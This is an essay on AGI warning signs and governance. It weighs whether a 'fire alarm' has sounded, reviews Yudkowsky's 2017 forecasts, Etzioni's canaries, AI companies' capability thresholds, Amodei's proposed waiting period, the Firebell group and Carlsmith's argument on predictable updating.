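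Mathematicians could hardly explain this away. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and nearly all of them answered before the October release. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each and required a video of an author explaining the work, because AI had made it easy to write papers without understanding them.

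So in one small field, a milestone produced something close to common knowledge, and people acted on it within months, but that knowledge was about mathematics. Someone who doubts that AGI is near can say that proofs are unusually easy to check and that AI still struggles with messier work, much as people could say after Deep Blue that chess had turned out to be easy. The argument is weaker this time because the models weren't built only for mathematics, but it is still respectable.

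### When people say that AGI is already here

In September, Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said that AGI was here, which went further than any of the warnings. Brockman called the release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and Brockman is president of the company that made Astra, so both gain if people believe them. But Brockman had presumably also seen models that outsiders hadn't, which is a reason not to ignore him.

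The AGI Society responded by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950, when Alan Turing suggested asking whether a judge could tell a machine from a person by conversation. For Turing's test, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Its list also includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do the jobs people are paid to do. Astra's scores on modern benchmarks were also inconclusive. By OpenAI's figures, it had almost mastered FrontierMath but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Nobody had yet tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of AGI.

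Marcus answered Huang with the ten tasks he and Brundage agreed on in 2024. People may disagree about whether an AI should have to write a prizewinning screenplay, but Marcus couldn't have chosen the tasks to exclude Astra, because it didn't exist yet. Huang and Brockman hadn't named any test, so nothing Astra did could have shown that they were wrong.

Yudkowsky's claim that nothing short of a working AGI will be a fire alarm suggests that a working AGI would be one, but the dispute over Astra makes this doubtful. If Huang and Brockman are right, AGI has been available to the public for three months, yet most experts don't accept that it exists. If they are wrong, well-informed people can mistakenly believe that AGI has arrived.

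People would argue less about whether AGI had arrived if an AI took over the internet, and Yudkowsky may have been thinking of something that dramatic. But if AI passes the human level in mathematics one year and in office work two years later, people might never agree on a day when AGI arrived. Anyone who plans to start worrying when it arrives could still be waiting while others argue about whether it already has.

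### How Yudkowsky's forecasts have done

The essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* contains several forecasts that events have begun to test. The results are provisional because most of the forecasts are about the last years before AGI, and nobody knows whether those years have begun.

| Forecast from 2017 | Position in December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| No sign short of AGI will convince everyone | Experts' dates still range from 2027 to 2050 or later | Right |
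| People will keep naming things AI can't do as it masters the old ones | They do, with new examples | Right |
| Heads of leading laboratories will mock fears of extinction | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share them | Mostly wrong |
| Any general panic will have a silly cause and concern trivial dangers | The biggest wave of fear followed an insider's resignation and was about extinction | Mostly wrong |
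| A warning won't make careless authorities competent | Governments have set up reviews and audits, mostly voluntary | Unclear |

Yudkowsky was right that sceptics would keep pointing to things AI couldn't do, but wrong about which things. He imagined them saying, shortly before AGI, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and sceptics point instead to its weaknesses in judgement and learning on the job.

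The forecast about laboratory heads was partly right. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023. But he was the exception among people in such positions, while Yudkowsky had expected his view to be typical.

Yudkowsky's forecast about panic also has some support. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and opponents of data centres won nearly all of them. The opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). These concerns aren't trivial to residents facing higher bills, but they have little to do with AGI.

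In his two clearest misses, he expected people to be less willing to express serious fear than they turned out to be. His reading of the smoke experiment was supposed to explain that reluctance. His forecast that no sign will convince everyone has held up best, but it was also the least likely to fail.

### Whether an alarm has sounded

There is good reason to think that an alarm as Yudkowsky describes it has sounded, because people can now largely act on the danger without looking foolish. In 2017, a student who said that AI might kill everyone risked ridicule from senior researchers. Students and legislators who say so now can quote the people who run the laboratories, and Berkowitz describes members of Congress begging to stay in session to deal with AI. Some people haven't acted, but that doesn't rule out an alarm, because people also stay in their seats when real fire alarms ring.

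There is an equally serious case that this is still smoke and not a fire alarm. The heads of the laboratories agreed that progress should be slower, but not that AGI would arrive by any particular date, and Berkowitz points out that they may not agree on what "slow" means. Influential people have also accepted an innocent explanation for every sign since 2022: that the letter was cautious planning, that Coxon had no proof, that the September statements were a bid for regulatory capture, and that the proofs were only mathematics. People who want AI to slow down still have to win an argument first, whereas a fire alarm gets people to leave a building without one.

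Which reading is better depends on whose behaviour an alarm is supposed to change. The word "alarm" fits the laboratories well, since hardly anyone there now has to pretend to be calm, but it fits the US government badly because the president publicly rejected the warning.

But the laboratories also show that ending the pretence may not be enough. According to Stanciuc, everyone involved appears to believe that the risk is real, and nobody believes that they can stop alone. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and making the situation common knowledge doesn't solve it.

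Now suppose the companies come to believe that racing is dangerous, and that each loses 2 points if either races. Racing alone is now worth 2 points, less than the 3 for slowing down together. Each company will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, but it will still race if it expects the other to race, because −1 is better than −2. In this case common knowledge of the danger does help, provided each company can also check what the other is doing. The auditors due by 31 December could become a modest check on six American companies, but they won't cover any company in China.

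## Warning signals agreed in advance

People who can't agree on what a sign means after it appears could try to agree beforehand. British mine rescue teams relied on this kind of arrangement until the 1980s. They carried canaries underground because carbon monoxide, which has no smell, affects a small bird sooner than a person. When the bird fell off its perch, the men left without having to debate whether the air was bad.

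An alarm built for AGI would need what the miners had:

- a defined test, so that people can't dispute whether the sign has appeared
- agreement on what the sign means, reached before anyone knows the result
- enough lead time to do something about the danger
- a response fixed beforehand
- someone with the standing to sound the alarm and be taken seriously

Lead time is probably the hardest of these to arrange. Experiments on animals showed roughly how much warning a bird would give, but nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody has measured what happens shortly before it.

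### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed "canaries" for AGI in *MIT Technology Review*, meaning milestones that would warn of its approach. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four: machines that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test, such as Winograd schemas. Etzioni left out the full Turing test because he thought AI would pass it too late to give useful warning. Once AI reached one of the milestones, he expected there to be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

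The Winograd warning signal had arguably appeared before Etzioni published, since a language model had scored 90% on the original schemas in 2019. A comment under the LessWrong post *Response to Oren Etzioni* cites a rise from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people, as an example of how progress can surprise you. It adds that even a human-level score would be much less impressive than passing a full Turing test with an expert examiner, because a narrow, fixed format is easier to game. That view was sensible, but it also meant that the signal could appear without alarming anyone.

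Self-driving cars have partly met Etzioni's test. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver in several cities, but they can't yet drive everywhere a person can.

AI doctors are also a partial success. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its diagnostic system solved 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases, while experienced doctors solved 20%. But the doctors had to work without the books, colleagues and software they would use in practice. Diagnosing written cases is also only part of a doctor's job, and Etzioni had in mind something closer to the whole job.

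Etzioni's remaining canary, machines that formulate their own learning problems, is the one closest to AI research. Models can now choose experiments more efficiently than experts when someone supplies the problem and a way to score the answers. They are weaker at deciding which problems are worth studying, and that is closer to what Etzioni meant.

AI has reached one of Etzioni's four canary milestones and is at varying distances from the other three. It is hard to be more exact because words like "fully" and "doctor" are vague. No government or company had promised to act when AI reached a milestone, and Etzioni had no authority to make them. Two of his canaries may also be poor indicators of AGI. Engineers can build a robotaxi that is useless for anything else, and, as noted in the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, widely used robotaxis and AI doctors would already have required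 some progress on safety.

His reassurance depends mostly on the claim that there would be ample time after a canary collapses. He had no way to measure that time, and someone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that it will be too short has good reason to start work before any canary collapses.

### Mapping which milestones lead to which

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose the signs. They would ask a range of experts, rather than one person, which milestones matter and which of them make others possible. The experts would then combine their answers in a causal graph, where an arrow from one milestone to another means that the first helps bring about the second. A milestone with many arrows leading out of it is a good candidate for a canary, because reaching it should lead to progress toward several others.

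Suppose the experts agree that a lasting memory would help AI learn on the job, manage long projects and work with the same team for months. They also agree that managing long projects would help it automate research. Memory would then help with three other abilities directly and be two steps from automated research, so it is worth watching closely. Writing a prize-winning screenplay might be just as impressive, but it is a poor early warning if it doesn't help AI gain other abilities.

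Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with one example on harmful effects of language models and another on progress towards high-level machine intelligence, a term close to AGI. They also want the people whom AI will affect to have a say in how society governs it, and think early warnings would give the public time to take part. Public involvement would help people agree on the alarms and give the alarms more authority, since people are more likely to respect an alarm they helped to choose.

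The map shows the order of the steps but not whether the next one will take six months or ten years, so someone still has to estimate the lead time. The arrows can also be wrong. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus might have drawn one from a human-like sense of the whole chessboard to good chess, but computers came to play well without that sense. An expert map is therefore most useful if people keep revising it, although each revision makes it easier to argue about whether the alarm has sounded.

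### Capability thresholds at the AI companies

AI companies have come closest to building alarms of this kind. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will do something, such as improve its security before releasing a model. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have become a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI policy.)

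Most of the thresholds are for particular dangers, mainly help with weapons and hacking, and are of little use for judging how far away AGI is. A few are for AI that speeds up AI research, and these are the closest thing the companies have to an alarm for AGI.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model that passed a threshold only under a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3. The company also had to check whether the model needed still more protection. That month Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. So the alarm worked, at least to the extent that the company followed its policy without waiting for certainty.

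OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. A model is Critical in self-improvement if, for example, it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and in hacking in February 2026. The rewrite allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

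Under its framework, Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and tests for an earlier alert level, so that it has some warning before a model becomes dangerous. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company then has to work out a response plan, which is more flexible than committing to a response in advance but gives outsiders less to hold it to.

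Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards moved into the second group. GovAI cautiously defends the change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. That may be right, but the change is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build an alarm. A promise to stop is easy to make while the threshold is far away, but once a model gets close, keeping the promise means falling behind rivals who never made one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

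Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. These changed the thresholds as well as the responses: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There are good reasons to correct a badly drawn threshold, but an alarm is less convincing if the company being tested can change the threshold shortly before the result.

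### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The threshold for AI research is crossed when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

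*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it released Claude Mythos 5.2, with a document saying it didn't think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

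As Zinner notes, the two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. Counting expected models is also sensible, since an alarm that sounds only once the dangerous model exists gives no lead time. But the episode shows how hard the test is to define. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide range, and not all of the speed-up came from AI, so careful people could disagree about whether the company had met the threshold, or when.

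If anything counts as a planned alarm for automated AI research, this does. Anthropic raised it itself, in a sentence of an amended prospectus, which is an unusual place for a warning. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, and Anthropic kept selling the models it had released the day before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company had already planned a policy on the speed of research, separate from the safety of each model. The threshold was therefore met about two months before that policy was due.

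### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law that would rely less on judging whether AI had crossed a line. The law's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and government power over the pace of the most advanced development.

Under the speed limit, a company that has trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei is worried about AI that builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

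The proposal cleverly avoids the need to agree that AGI is near by applying a waiting period to every much stronger model. A fire alarm would require people to agree that this moment is different from all the earlier ones, which they find very hard. Under the proposal, someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" stronger and what evaluators should find out before the wait ends.

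In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time the wait would gain. He generously assumed that the wait started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small.

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
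| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland says the estimates are highly uncertain, and they depend on a model that expects very fast progress. They are still useful for judging scale. If making AI safe takes many years, as Lifland thinks, a delay of five months is far too short.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed a training run. The delay lasted six weeks, but research continued throughout. Lifland uses a model to estimate that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

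*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) makes a simpler calculation. If Anthropic can still stop its AI for six more generations, and nothing else progresses during each wait, six waits of 14 days add up to a delay of 84 days. Häggström finds this hopelessly small for a company that might destroy the world, and thinks it should slow down whatever its rivals do. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

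Lifland's objection to capability thresholds in general is more relevant to building an alarm. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that is too dangerous. Lifland agrees, but he expects these decisions to involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an auditor could check without judging what a model can do. People would still disagree about how low to set the cap and how to include companies in China.

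### Firebell

Katja Grace doubts that societies usually wait for an alarm, but she is now trying to create one. In *Memo*, Grace (2026) describes Firebell, a group that people would join by endorsing a statement that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. Members would then "make noise", mostly by telling others and getting them to join. Grace hadn't settled the statement's wording when she posted the plan on 24 November.

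They would have a private forum and a shared collection of ideas, such as raising the subject at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians or wearing bell earrings. Other ideas are to ring real bells across a city at 8 p.m. every night, or outside a laboratory "when they step further into danger". Grace is also considering leaderboards for members who recruit the most people.

Firebell could help with pluralistic ignorance. In Granovetter's crowd, people join in once enough others have, so they need to be able to see how many have joined. A list of members, or the sound of bells from other streets, would show a worried person that others share their concern. Keeping to one simple statement should also make the group's message less likely to drift.

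It lacks most of the other parts of a built alarm. Members join because they already think there is an emergency, so a new member is evidence about opinion, not about AI. A bell that rings every night gives no information about what happened that day, and neighbours may learn to ignore it, as people do with a faulty smoke detector. Bells outside laboratories could be informative, but only if the group decided beforehand which steps count as dangerous. The response is also circular at first, because everyone who hears the alarm is asked to sound it. Convinced politicians would still need to know what to do, which was the main objection to the call on LessWrong in 2022.

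### What to believe before the sign appears

Even a perfect alarm would not justify ignoring the danger until it rings. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. His main point, which follows from ordinary probability, is that your belief today must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one.

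Suppose a certain sign has a 50% chance of appearing in the next year. If it appears, you will put an 80% chance on AGI arriving within ten years. If it doesn't, you will put the chance at 20%. Your belief today should then be

(0.5 × 80%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 50%

If there is a 50% chance that the sign will appear this year and raise your belief in AGI within ten years to 80%, your belief today should be 40%, even if the sign's absence would convince you that AGI was impossible in that time. People often say something closer to 20% because the sign hasn't appeared yet, but this treats the year as if it were already over.

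Carlsmith's own example was whether GPT-6, then years away, would be "scary smart". Someone might think this 80% likely, and expect to put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. They should then put the risk at 42% today. He worried that people would say 10% because a distant model doesn't feel frightening, then jump to 50% when they tried it. He had noticed this in himself when he first used one of the new language models. Part of him reacted as if to a fire alarm, although he had expected AI to get that good.

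He also found the mistake in a report he had written, which gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the necessary kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI did exist. When he imagined actually facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low.

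The rule limits how much you can expect a belief to grow. You should never think there is more than a 50% chance that it will double, or a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. If you are at 1% and think there is a 20% chance that you will later be at 10%, those cases alone bring the average to 2%, so you should already be above 1%. The same limit applies to people almost certain of disaster. Someone at 99.99% should think there is less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

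It can still be reasonable to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign a mile downstream. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. You can predict this rise today, but it is small, and the 20% chance of dropping to zero balances it. Someone whose estimate jumps to 50% when no sign appears must have been wrong before or be wrong now.

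The rule applies only to beliefs that you expect to hold for good reasons, so it doesn't cover every fear you expect to have. A person with a phobia of flying knows that they will be terrified on the plane, but that is no reason to think now that the plane will crash. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more of what happened by then, but he admits that this is a judgement call.

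Waiting can still be reasonable, because believing there is a 50% chance that AGI is near doesn't commit anyone to spending money today. Suppose AGI will arrive in six years if it is near, preparing for it takes three years, and the sign will either appear within one year or not at all. A government that waits for the sign will still have two years to spare, and may avoid an expensive, unnecessary programme. If preparation takes six years, waiting for the same sign would make the government late. Waiting also makes sense only if the sign would change the decision, which it wouldn't for a government that would prepare whether the chance was 20% or 80%.
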